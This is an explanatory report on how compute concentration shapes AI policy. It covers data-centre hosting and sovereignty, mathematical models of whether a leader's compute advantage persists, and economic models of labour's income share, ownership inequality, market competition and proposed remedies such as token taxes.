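International law lets a state regulate what happens on its territory and what its own companies do abroad. Brazil and the United States can therefore both regulate a data centre in Brazil that an American company operates. The American Cloud Act of 2018 allows warrants for data that American companies hold in any country, and China's National Intelligence Law may have a similar reach. Richardson and colleagues point out that control depends on enforcement, international agreements and the company's cooperation as well as a legal claim.

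Hosting data centres mostly gives a government the power to block their construction or operation. It can refuse a building permit, demand an inspection or cut off the electricity, and the operator can't easily move the building. The government has a harder time using the chips itself, because the operator decides who may rent them and on what terms. Hosting therefore helps a government that wants to keep certain AI systems off its territory more than one that wants computing power for its own universities and ministries.

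A data centre may also serve customers in another country. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that Chinese companies rent about a fifth of China's AI compute abroad, much of it in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk's estimate in April was more than a third. A guest in ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* said that Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia all ranked among the world's eight largest importers of AI chips relative to the size of their economies. In November 2026 the United States began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to these four countries and Brazil, but exempted buyers headquartered in the United States. A host country can therefore get new chips more easily if it lets an American company own them.

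Foreign companies operate many of the most expensive AI sites, so a country that insists on domestic ownership may end up with a smaller or slower data centre, or none. Serious setbacks, such as delays, cancellations or too few customers, were reported at about 12 percent of the 775 projects. Large data centres use land, water and electricity whoever owns them.

The European Union's Cloud and AI Development Act sets four tiers of sovereignty, with stricter rules on European ownership and location for more sensitive work (Tech Policy Press, *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying*). American companies have responded to such demands by selling "sovereign" services that give customers more local control over data and machines. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* concludes that these services often change how a country depends on foreign suppliers. Brookings (2026)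 recommends that countries accept some dependence and manage it, for example by using several suppliers and software that can move between them. That seems realistic for most countries, given that even Finland's publicly owned supercomputer runs on American chips.

No one knows how much computing power each country uses. A Kenyan company can rent chips in Ireland, and a hospital in Peru can use a model that runs in Virginia, so a country in the Compute Desert may have plenty of access or very little. Measuring use would require records of whose work runs in each data centre, which cloud companies do not publish. Norway now requires data-centre operators to register with the government and provide basic details of their capacity and workloads.

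## Mathematical models of whether a lead in compute lasts

Chips become cheaper and training methods improve, so a developer with a fixed budget can train a better model each year. The largest holders of compute benefit from the same improvements, and they usually raise their spending as well. Three papers have used mathematical models to work out whether the largest holders' lead lasts. In all three, small developers can eventually afford a given capability, but whether the lead disappears depends on how one measures it.

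### How a capability spreads

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the path from money to performance in two steps:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here, i is the money invested in training, f_h converts dollars into operations, and f_a converts operations into performance p, such as accuracy on a test. Both functions rise over time, so a given level of performance costs less each year. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. Training a model to correctly classify 93 percent of the photographs in a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. There is also a performance effect, in which a developer who keeps spending $1,000 gets a better model than before.

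Suppose that Capability X appears once a model's performance passes a certain level, and that a large investor, a company with a moderate budget and an individual are all trying to reach it. At first none of them can. As efficiency improves, the large investor reaches it, then the company, and finally the individual. By then the large investor has moved on to capabilities that the other two lack.

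Pilz and colleagues give no dates, but the delays can be calculated from an assumed rate of improvement. Suppose a dollar buys 3.92 times as much effective compute each year, and the large investor's budget stays at $100 million, the company's at $1 million and the individual's at $1,000. The company then reaches each capability ln(100) ÷ ln(3.92) ≈ 3.4 years after the large investor, and the individual reaches it about 8.4 years after the large investor.

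If a dangerous capability, such as helping to design a biological weapon, takes high performance, the largest investor in compute will probably have the first model capable of it. That investor can prepare defences before others catch up, provided it notices the danger, which some developers may do only after release. It can use its better model, or run more copies of it, to find software flaws before attackers do. This may not work in biology, where even a strong model might not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker one designed. Some specialised systems also need little compute. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, took about 10²⁰ operations to train, roughly a thousandth of what OpenAI's language model GPT-3 did in the same year.

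A leader's advantage can shrink when useful performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, so the largest investors have had little left to gain and others have caught up. But in a zero-sum contest, such as a lawsuit or high-speed trading, the leader may keep winning even after its absolute advantage has almost gone, because a tiny advantage can be enough to win. Leaders can also keep customers who find it inconvenient to switch.

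The simple version of the model assumes that budgets stay constant, that developers have equal access to better methods, and that none of them uses another's models. Pilz and colleagues also relax these assumptions. Growing investment and secret methods widen the leader's advantage, while paid access, open-weight releases and theft spread capabilities faster. They do not calculate which effect is larger.

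### A gap in loss that rises and then falls

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, put numbers on the problem. They compare a leader whose spending grows every year with a "meek" developer who always spends $1,000 on a model. Their measure of performance is loss, which is lower when a language model gives higher probability to the token that actually comes next in a text. For a model trained efficiently with C operations, they use the formula

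L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Even a perfect model could not achieve a loss below 1.7, because no model can predict text with certainty. The first term is the reducible loss, which more compute can lower. Halving it takes almost 90 times as much compute.

Each year, a dollar buys both developers 1.4 times as many operations, and better algorithms make each operation 2.8 times as effective. The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows 1.4 × 2.8 = 3.92-fold a year. The leader also multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year, so its effective compute grows about 14-fold. Gundlach and colleagues got 3.57 by dividing the fivefold yearly growth in the largest models' training compute by the 1.4-fold improvement in hardware.

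Both developers start with $1,000, which buys about 10²⁰ operations. At that point the reducible loss is 1070 × 10^(−3.1) ≈ 0.85. After t years the difference between their losses is

gap = 0.85 × [3.92^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t)]

| Years | Leader's spending relative to the meek developer's | Meek developer's loss | Leader's loss | Gap | Ratio of reducible losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0 | 1 |
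| 1 | 3.6 | 2.39 | 2.26 | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| 3.3 | about 70 | 2.12 | 1.92 | 0.20 | 1.9 |
| 5 | about 580 | 1.99 | 1.81 | 0.18 | 2.7 |
| 10 | about 336,000 | 1.80 | 1.71 | 0.09 | 7.2 |

The meek developer's reducible loss falls by 19 percent a year and the leader's by 34 percent. At first this widens the gap. Later the leader has so little reducible loss left that removing 34 percent of it achieves less than removing 19 percent of the meek developer's larger amount. The gap peaks when both are falling equally fast, which happens when the meek developer's reducible loss is ln(14) ÷ ln(3.92) ≈ 1.93 times the leader's. The time this takes is

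t = ln(1.93) ÷ (0.155 × ln 3.57) ≈ 3.3 years

After ten years, the leader spends about $336 million on a model and the meek developer still spends $1,000, but the gap between their models is less than half its peak. The timing of the peak is sensitive to the exponent. With an exponent of 0.057, from an earlier scaling law, the gap peaks after nine or ten years.

It is debatable whether a gap of 0.09 is small. Gundlach and colleagues calculate how many tokens of text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts better, with a 5 percent chance of error. For the example, their formula gives about 13 tokens at the peak, 30 after ten years and 220 after twenty. Thirty tokens is a sentence or two, so an ideal observer could still easily tell the models apart after ten years.

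The leader's advantage in time also keeps growing. After ten years the meek developer's model matches the one the leader had after 5.2 years, a lag of 4.8 years, and after twenty years the lag is 9.6 years. The losses still converge because each further year of progress reduces loss by less.

Catching up is easier for someone who only runs models. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a fixed inference budget can run a model that is effectively nine times larger each year. Under efficient scaling, training a model nine times larger takes about 81 times the compute, so this user gains on the leader much faster than the meek developer does. The calculation assumes somebody makes such models available.

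The real-world evidence in the paper is mixed. Models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens came closer to the best models on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge. For models with a fixed number of parameters, the gap seemed to stay constant or grow, though the data were sparse. According to *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026), developers improve more in the capabilities where they lag. Diminishing returns could explain that pattern, but the study cannot establish the cause.

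### Meek and mighty metrics

The gap closes in this example because the calculation subtracts one loss from another. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) examines which other measures of performance behave the same way. All three people who wrote the earlier paper also worked on this one.

They treat a metric as a smooth function P(C) that never falls as effective training compute C rises. Two developers start with the same amount C₀. The smaller one's compute grows by a factor of a each year and the larger one's by a factor of b, with b > a > 1. The metric is meek if, for every such a, b and C₀,

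P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀) → 0 as t → ∞

Otherwise it is mighty. The gap on a mighty metric may grow forever or settle at a constant size.

Every metric with an upper bound is meek. Both developers' compute grows without limit, so both scores approach the same upper bound and the difference between them shrinks to zero. This applies to any test scored from 0 to 100 percent. It also applies to loss, with its sign reversed so that higher is better, because loss cannot fall below a minimum.

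Metrics without an upper bound can be of either kind. If performance equals log C, the gap after t years is t × (ln b − ln a), which grows forever. If performance equals log log C, the gap is

ln(t ln b + ln C₀) − ln(t ln a + ln C₀)

As t grows, the starting compute matters less and less, and the gap approaches ln(ln b ÷ ln a). With the example's growth rates, this limit is ln(1.93) ≈ 0.66. The gap never closes, so log log C is mighty, though barely. Fogelson and colleagues prove that an unbounded metric is meek exactly when it grows more slowly than log log C, that is, when P(C) ÷ log log C approaches zero. The proof assumes that the metric grows in a reasonably regular way.

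This is extremely slow growth. Going from 10²⁰ to 10⁴⁰ operations raises log log C by only 0.69. Few unbounded metrics used in practice are likely to grow more slowly, so whether a lead lasts usually depends on whether the metric has a ceiling.

The last column of the table shows the effect of this choice. Both columns describe the same models with the same losses, but the gap in loss falls from 0.20 to 0.09 between the peak and the tenth year, while the ratio of reducible losses rises from 1.9 to 7.2. The ratio equals the spending ratio raised to the power 0.155, so it grows by 22 percent a year without limit. The logarithm of this ratio is the gap on a mighty metric, the negative logarithm of reducible loss.

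Neither calculation is simply the correct one. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has a unit that always represents the same amount of improvement, the way a degree Celsius always represents the same difference in temperature. If so, a graph of a shrinking gap cannot by itself show that a lead is becoming less important, and one also has to know what people want the model to do.

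### Success rates, task lengths and playing strength

For a task of many steps, either the difference or the ratio may matter. If a model makes a mistake on each step with probability ε, and mistakes are independent, its chance of completing n steps is (1 − ε)ⁿ. The number of steps it can complete with probability q is therefore

n = ln(q) ÷ ln(1 − ε) ≈ −ln(q) ÷ ε

Suppose the meek developer's model makes a mistake on 1 percent of steps after ten years. If mistakes are proportional to reducible loss, the leader's model makes them on 0.14 percent. On a ten-step task, the meek model succeeds 90 percent of the time and the leader's model 99 percent. But the longest task the meek model can complete half the time has 69 steps, compared with about 500 for the leader's model. Someone who assigns short tasks and checks the results would notice a modest difference, but someone who wants to delegate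 a long project could give the leader's model one about seven times as long at the same success rate.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced a measure of this kind for AI agents. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of the tasks that it completes half the time, where length means how long people typically take. Fogelson and colleagues use it to compare the frontier with a developer whose spending stays fixed from the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. They assume that the frontier's time horizon doubles every seven months, and that the fixed-budget developer moves along the same path at 55 percent of the speed. Their published constants give these results:

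| Years after GPT-4 | Frontier's time horizon | Fixed-budget developer's time horizon | Frontier's success on four-hour tasks | Fixed-budget developer's success on four-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37 hours | 2.6 hours | 87% | 41% |
| 10 | about 14,000 hours | 67 hours | 99.9% | 92% |

Between the fifth and tenth years, the difference in success rate on four-hour tasks shrinks from 46 percentage points to 8, while the ratio of time horizons grows from about 15 to more than 200. Fogelson and colleagues present the comparison as an illustration, not a forecast. Frontier time horizons have recently grown faster than the seven-month doubling implies.

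Games show the same contrast. In a standard model of playing strength, a player with strength γ₁ beats one with strength γ₂ with probability γ₁ ÷ (γ₁ + γ₂). Experiments with board games suggest that strength rises as a power of training compute, so strength is a mighty metric if it has no upper limit. The win rate against a fixed opponent is a meek metric because it cannot exceed 100 percent. If a human chess champion has a strength of 1, a phone program 100 and a data-centre program 10,000, then, ignoring draws, the phone program beats the champion about 99 percent of the time and the data-centre program about 99.99 percent. That difference hardly matters to the champion, but the data-centre program also beats the phone program about 99 percent of the time.

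If a prize goes only to the best competitor, the size of the lead may not matter. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of a government contract awarded to the top-scoring model. In the loss example, the leader would win that contract every year, including the twentieth, when the gap is only 0.01. The definitions of meek and mighty do not cover such prizes, because the prizes depend on several developers' performance at once. Chance can reduce the leader's advantage, since a slightly weaker model may sometimes score higher.

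Some dangers, like bounded metrics, have a ceiling. Once a model can reliably guide a novice through the difficult steps of making a weapon, further improvement may add little to the harm, and as costs fall, many developers will eventually have such a model. The number of computer systems an attacker can target at once has no such ceiling. A government could therefore face dangerous capabilities held by many developers while the largest holders of compute remain far ahead in other respects.

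### Secret methods and methods that need scale

All these calculations assume that small developers benefit fully from algorithmic progress, which may not be true. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimates how much developers gain from their own methods. It relates the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to their training compute, release period and developer. It defines a developer's "secret sauce" as any advantage its models had after accounting for compute and release period.

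Compute explained 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier. From the best model of the first period to the best of the last, training compute grew about 5,000-fold, while progress in shared methods contributed a factor of 7.5. Proprietary methods mattered more for smaller models. Some developers needed up to 61 times less compute than others for the same performance. The least compute that any major developer needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold, with shared and proprietary methods contributing about equally.

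These results support treating compute as the main input at the frontier, but they suggest that a meek developer cannot count on benefiting from every improvement in efficiency. The estimates are uncertain because companies rarely publish the training compute of their largest models. The main analysis also leaves out reasoning models, which use extra compute to work through a problem before answering.

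In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with old and new methods to test whether the newer methods help more at larger scales. Most innovations saved about the same proportion of compute at every scale tested, and together these reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. The switch to the transformer was the exception, because its proportional saving grew with scale. Other published methods may also help large developers more than small ones.

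Extending these trends to about 10²² operations, the general trend among notable models in 2023 though far below the largest, gives an efficiency gain of about 3,360-fold since 2012. At 10¹⁶ operations, the gain over the same period might be only 20-fold. The transformer and a better balance between model size and training data account for 88 percent of the larger gain on a logarithmic scale, and the benefit of both depends on scale. However, the test models had fewer than 30 million parameters, and the extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude of compute. Better tuning of the older design might also have narrowed the difference.

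Suppose the meek developer gets only half of algorithmic progress on a logarithmic scale, because the rest is secret or works only for large models. Its algorithms then improve 1.67-fold a year instead of 2.8-fold. Under the loss formula, the gap peaks at 0.34 after about four years. After ten years it is still 0.21, which is larger than the peak in the original example, though it eventually closes. Fogelson and colleagues point out that neither secrecy nor scale-dependent progress makes a meek metric mighty, as long as the smaller developer's effective compute keeps growing exponentially.

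### The cost of running models

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, combined test results with the prices of running models from April 2024 to November 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell about five- to tenfold a year, and better algorithms accounted for about a threefold fall a year. Over the same period, the cost of running frontier models rose three- to 18-fold a year because the models were larger and generated more text while reasoning.

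A user with a fixed budget can therefore soon afford what used to be the best performance, while the current best becomes more expensive. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, about half of the measured progress was associated with higher spending on inference. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that rapid growth in the compute used to run models would make open-weight models less important. A free copy of a model is worth less if each good answer requires a lot of computation.

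Unequal inference budgets need not produce a permanent gap in scores on a single test, because scores have a ceiling. Time horizons have no ceiling in principle, but so far the returns to extra inference have also diminished sharply there. However, the amount of work an actor can do grows with the number of copies of a model it can run. Fogelson and colleagues leave open how much this extra work is worth economically.

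### Leads that matter before the gap closes

Proofs about the long run do not show how much can happen in the meantime. In the original loss example, the gap after ten years is about the same as it was after eight months. A leader could use those ten years to win customers, acquire more chips or gain political influence, and some of these advantages might outlast its models' technical lead.

The lead might also grow if AI systems take over AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on four AI laboratories from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether research labour can replace compute. In one version of their model it can, so a leader's AI systems might speed up progress without many more chips. In the other version, which accounted for the growing size of frontier models, research needs labour and compute together. Progress would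 then be slower without more chips, and whoever holds the most chips would have an advantage in research as well.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a much shorter transition, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months, and the second half of the improvement comes in the last three. The follower starts six months behind. Its speed is the sum of its own research a and a fraction δ of the remaining gap G, because it learns from the leader's advances:

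follower's speed = a + δG

If the leader stops when the gap is G₀, and the follower's own research continues at a constant speed, the follower catches up after

T = ln(1 + δG₀ ÷ a) ÷ δ

Learning from the leader slows as the gap closes, so catching up takes longer than the original lag. In Gan's main scenario, where research can also accelerate, about 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader's advances, and closing the six-month lag takes 12 months. A follower with as much compute as the leader needs only 4.4 months. In this model, inequality in compute gives the leader more time to pause without losing its place. Gan chose the numbers as illustrations and did not estimate them from real countries.

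On this timescale, the leader would complete the transition before the gap in loss started to close at 3.3 years, so the narrowing would hardly matter.

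## Economic models of who earns the income when compute does the work

Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, has modelled an economy in which AI does most of the work. In his model, the amount of compute in the world determines how much the economy produces. Wages stay above zero, but almost all income eventually goes to the owners of compute.

### Work that either people or computers can do

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that researchers eventually learn how to do every kind of economically useful work with a finite amount of compute, which is his definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). He also assumes that the world's stock of compute keeps growing without limit. For physical work, "compute" includes the energy a machine needs. He assumes that enough compute can make up for a missing human touch, so automating a therapist's work is possible but takes a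 lot of compute.

The amount of any kind of work that gets done is

work done = human labour + compute used ÷ α

where α is the compute needed to replace one unit of human labour. AGI makes α finite for every task. Automating everything could still be wasteful, because compute is scarce and some tasks need a great deal of it.

Restrepo calls a type of work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without either more of that work or an unlimited rise in its price. Producing energy, growing food and advancing science are likely examples. Other work is supplementary, meaning the economy can keep growing even if the amount of that work is fixed and its price stays bounded. Restrepo suggests crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics as examples.

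In the long run, compute does at least part of every bottleneck task. Suppose only people repaired power lines. The number of people is fixed in the model, so as compute grew, the economy would have more and more of everything except repairs. Eventually, moving compute into repairs would add more to output than using it anywhere else. People may keep repairing lines alongside the machines or move to supplementary work.

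When one trading partner is much larger than the other, it does best by producing some of everything essential, and the stock of compute eventually becomes the larger partner. This result therefore only seems to contradict the theory of comparative advantage, in which trading partners gain by specialising in what each does relatively well.

### Why wages settle at the value of the compute a worker saves

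Once compute can do all bottleneck work, a worker is interchangeable with some quantity of compute. Someone who does a task that would otherwise take 10 units of compute frees those 10 units for another use. If all work is a bottleneck, the economy's resources are its compute plus the compute that people save. Restrepo also assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles output. Output is then proportional to total resources:

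Y = A × (Q + H)

Y is output, Q is the stock of compute, and H is "human compute", the compute needed to replicate everyone's work. A is the output from one more unit of compute. Supplementary work that only people do adds another term, which is always smaller than the value of the compute needed to automate that work.

Suppose A is $1 and the economy has 1,000 units of compute and 100 workers, each of whom saves 10 units of compute. Output is $2,000, each worker earns $10, and workers together get half of all income. If the stock of compute grows to 99,000 units, output rises to $100,000. Each worker still earns $10, so workers together get 1 percent of income.

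Competition keeps the wage at $10. No employer would pay more, since renting the 10 units of compute that could replace the worker costs $10, and an employer who offered less would lose the worker to a rival. People whose supplementary work remains unautomated earn less than it would cost to replace them with compute, since otherwise employers would automate their work.

Output eventually grows at the same rate as compute, or faster if compute also does scientific research. Even then, Restrepo finds that output grows explosively only if compute does.

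Restrepo also proves that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did in an economy without any compute, though particular workers can earn less. If a small, representative group moved to a zone without AGI and worked as people did before, it would produce output worth its old wages. A competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so the move cannot raise total output. The group must therefore have been contributing at least its old wages before the move.

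How workers lose income depends on what limits automation. If chips are scarce, firms automate gradually and wages change smoothly. If chips are plentiful but better methods are scarce, a breakthrough can automate the last task that only one group of workers could do, and their pay drops suddenly.

The output formula does not include ownership, so in competitive markets a given stock of compute produces the same output whether one company or a billion households own it. This supports the view that ownership determines only who collects the rent from compute, but that rent is nearly all of the income in this economy.

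### The limit on labour's share

Since workers earn at most the value of the compute they save, labour's share of income can be no larger than human compute's share of all compute:

labour's share ≤ H ÷ (Q + H)

If a human brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁶ operations per second, 8 billion people together perform 8 × 10²⁵. The world's stock of AI chips at the end of 2025 was about 20 million H100 equivalents, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, for a total of roughly 2 × 10²². The brain figure is uncertain by orders of magnitude, and Restrepo gives a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸. The table shows the highest possible share for labour under three brain estimates.

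| Stock of compute (operations per second) | Brain at 10¹⁵ | Brain at 10¹⁶ | Brain at 10¹⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²² (end of 2025) | 99.8% | 99.98% | over 99.99% |
| 8 × 10²⁵ | 9% | 50% | 99% |
| 8 × 10²⁷ | 0.1% | 1% | 50% |

The stock would have to grow 4,000-fold to reach 8 × 10²⁵. If it kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would reach that level 8.7 years after the end of 2025, and 8 × 10²⁷ after 13.5 years. At this growth rate, a tenfold error in the brain estimate would shift these dates by only 2.4 years.

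Growth is far from certain to continue for that long. A 4,000-fold increase means 80 billion H100e, or ten for every person. At 1,000 watts each, they would draw about four times as much power as humanity now uses from all energy sources, so chips would have to become far more efficient.

The brain may also be a poor guide to how much compute a job requires. The rough digital-worker estimate puts the 2025 stock of compute at the equivalent of about 290 million people, so labour's maximum share would be 8 billion ÷ (8 billion + 0.29 billion), or 96.5 percent. The hardest tasks may need much more compute than that estimate assumes.

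The limit applies only after AI can do all bottleneck work, so the top row of the table is not a forecast of pay before then.

### The American labour share in 2026

American workers received 53.0 percent of the output of nonfarm businesses in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to preliminary figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Across the whole economy, employees' pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the same quarter, according to Commerce Department data reported in Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026).

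Labor's share of US income has fallen, which is consistent with Restrepo's model, but much of the fall came before modern AI. Labor's share in the nonfarm sector was 63.9 percent in early 2000, according to Popular Information (2026), and Fortune (January 2026) put the average for this decade at 55.6 percent. Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) attributes the long decline to weaker unions and the movement of factories abroad, and lists AI only as a possible recent cause.

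Some economists give AI a larger role. One told S&P Global (2026) that companies were investing heavily in data centres and that the returns were going mainly to shareholders. Even if this is correct, the mechanism differs from Restrepo's, because an investment boom can raise profits faster than wages while people still do nearly all the work.

In the model, output should grow as fast as compute once all bottlenecks are automated. The economy is far from that point. American nonfarm output grew 2.3 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while the world's AI compute had recently been more than doubling every year. Real hourly pay rose 1.0 percent, which fits the model but also many others, because wages can rise while labour's share falls. A better test would be whether pay for a particular job approaches the price of the compute that can do it equally well.

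### Scarce inputs, costly transitions and political power

In their *Discussion* of Restrepo's chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) question several of its assumptions, including that compute and labour are the only scarce inputs. Rare minerals, land or energy might limit growth no matter how much compute exists, and their owners would then take part of the income. Restrepo acknowledges that his proof about wages fails in this case, because people in the zone without AGI would have to compete with the AGI economy for land. He replies that the total of wages and land income would still rise, though workers who own no land would receive none of the land income.

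Thompson and colleagues also doubt that constant returns to scale describe what people want. As people get richer, they buy different things, some of which may be valuable because a person provides them. For example, few sports fans would pay to watch a machine play. If people spent a growing part of their income on such services, labour's share of total income might never approach zero.

Another objection is that Restrepo compares a fully automated economy with one that has no compute, but today's workers already benefit from using computers. Full automation might leave them worse off than partial automation does. Thompson and colleagues cite earlier research showing that wages have tended to fall when machines took over workers' most expert tasks.

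The transition could also be slow, because a person may still do a task more cheaply than an AI that is capable of it. Thompson and colleagues cite a 2024 study of computer vision in which human labour remained worthwhile for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. This argument for a slow transition looks weaker for language models, because the price of achieving a given test score has recently fallen much faster than that.

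Political power is the most serious problem for the claim that ownership affects only the rent. Restrepo assumes that competition sets wages, but Thompson and colleagues suggest that the owners of AI companies might become powerful enough to change how societies distribute income. If a few owners could hold down wages or block public transfers, concentrated ownership would directly affect workers' pay.

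### Who owns the companies that own the chips

If compute earns most of the income, income inequality will come to resemble inequality of ownership. The five hyperscalers that own most of the world's AI compute are all listed companies, so shareholders ultimately own much of the income from their chips.

The poorer half of American households held 1.1 percent of household-owned shares and mutual funds in early 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026). If households received AI income in proportion to these holdings, that half would get about one cent of every dollar. The richest 1 percent held $28.3 trillion in the third quarter of 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 1%* (2026). Federal Reserve data also show that the next 9 percent held $20.9 trillion, and that the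 richest 0.1 percent held $13.3 trillion, nearly half of the top 1 percent's total.

Pensions spread ownership more widely. Many workers save in defined-contribution plans, which often hold shares and pay out according to how their investments perform. Households between the 99th and 99.9th percentiles of wealth held 10.6 percent of these savings, and the top 0.1 percent held 1.2 percent, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Defined Contribution Pension Entitlements* (2026). Together, the richest 1 percent held about 12 percent, far less than their share of directly held stocks. But a pension saver usually gets only the returns, while a fund manager votes the shares and company executives decide how to use the chips.

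*Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) estimates how unequal incomes might become using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. The paper puts the coefficient at 0.42 for American incomes and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone owned the same mix of assets, the income coefficient would rise to about 0.75. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

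In practice, richer and poorer people hold different mixes of assets. Housing makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and a cheap house contributes nothing to AI production. The coefficient for publicly traded stocks is above 0.9, and 42 percent of Americans owned none in 2022. Private companies, which most small savers cannot invest in, have grown from 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 to 19 percent.

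Trammell and Patel expect the gap between rich and poor to keep widening after automation, because rich people tend to save more and earn higher returns. In the past, this process partly corrected itself. Extra tools are of little use without extra workers, so as capital accumulated, its returns fell and wages rose. Robots that need no workers would remove this correction. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which is to combine imported machines with underused labour.

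Albrecht (2026) points out in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that this conclusion rests on several separate assumptions. One is how long equipment lasts. If chips become obsolete in a few years, owners must spend much of their income on replacements, so their net share of income is smaller than their gross share. The Gini estimates also assume that today's pattern of ownership persists, but new savings plans or public funds could spread ownership more widely.

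### Fierce competition or a few winners

Restrepo's model assumes perfect competition, but a few AI companies might be able to charge much more than their costs. In 2023, when Korinek and Vipra first studied the market, OpenAI had a clear technical lead (*Concentrating Intelligence*, 2024). By November 2024, 16 laboratories had models better than the original GPT-4, and OpenAI had cut the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92 percent in under 20 months.

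Korinek and Vipra compare this with Bertrand competition, in which sellers of nearly identical products undercut each other until the price barely covers the cost of serving one more customer. Users benefit, but the sellers may never recover the fixed cost of training their models.

Such losses can lead to concentration later. If frontier developers could together earn $100 billion from customers after running costs, and staying at the frontier cost each $20 billion, the market could support five developers. If that cost tripled while earnings only doubled, it could support three. Korinek and Vipra consider it unclear whether costs or revenues will grow faster. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a crash could let the dominant companies absorb their rivals, as happened with railroads.

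Feedback loops could also favour a leader. Users supply data that improves a model, and the better model attracts more users. In simulations from *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026), the market tips from several competitors to a single winner when this loop is strong enough. Korinek and Vipra note that user data is not the main source of improvement, and that lagging firms can catch up if extra data brings sharply diminishing returns. They also discuss a loop more specific to AI, in which a laboratory uses its best model internally to build the next one faster.

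Customers may also pay a lot for a small advantage. Noahpinion's *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money*, from April 2026, gives cybersecurity as an example, because a defender needs a model at least as good as the attacker's. It also quotes the economist Jason Furman's opposing view that the leading edge of AI has become "fiercely competitive", and accepts that rivals could still catch up and drive down profits.

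Competition among AI developers does not by itself spread income widely. If developers undercut one another while chips are scarce, the profits go to whoever owns or designs the chips. Korinek and Vipra found both conditions in 2024, when many developers were competing and Nvidia sold an estimated 98 percent of data-centre graphics chips. In Restrepo's model, labour's share of income approaches zero even under perfect competition. A monopoly would raise prices for users and concentrate the income among fewer shareholders.

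A cloud company that develops its own models might deny rivals the compute they need. But a company that makes both chips and models can avoid paying a supplier's markup and charge its customers less.

### Taxes, income transfers and shares in compute

Governments now raise much of their revenue from wages, and automation would shrink that source. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, use a formula by the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most revenue that taxes on labour can raise, as a share of GDP:

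maximum revenue = s ÷ (1 + εs)

Here s is labour's share of income, and ε measures how strongly taxes reduce the amount of taxable labour. With ε at 0.5, the maximum is about 42 percent of GDP when labour's share is 53 percent, but only 9.5 percent when that share is 10 percent.

Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax, which would charge AI providers a percentage of what they bill customers for the text their models process and generate. The customer's country would collect the tax, so countries without data centres could also benefit. A drawback of taxing computing operations instead is that providers of more efficient models would owe less tax for the same work.

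The tax would cover only final consumption, to avoid discouraging investment. This leaves a large gap, because a company that replaced its accountants with AI agents would owe nothing on the tokens it used as a business input. Companies could also avoid the tax by running open-weight models on their own chips. Auditors cannot yet reliably count the hidden tokens that models generate while reasoning. Powerful countries might retaliate, as the United States threatened to over European digital services taxes.

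Trammell and Patel favour a progressive tax on capital itself. It would reach large owners directly, but they could invest in countries with lower taxes. At a 5 percent return, an investor who put all new money into a lower-tax country would need about a decade to have twice as much there as in the higher-tax one, but at a 100 percent return this would take a year or less. The tax would therefore need international coordination, and it would slow growth by discouraging saving.

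Restrepo mentions that a government could share the gains by paying everyone a universal income, or by treating compute as a public resource, like land, and distributing the returns. A related idea, universal basic compute, would give each person computing time to use, sell or pool with others.

| Remedy | What people receive | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Token tax | Public services or cash | Misses AI that businesses use internally |
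| Universal income | Cash | A later government can cut it |
| Shares in companies or a public fund | Dividends, and perhaps votes | Someone must pay for the shares, and people may sell them |
| Universal basic compute | Computing time | Worth little more than cash if anyone can rent chips |
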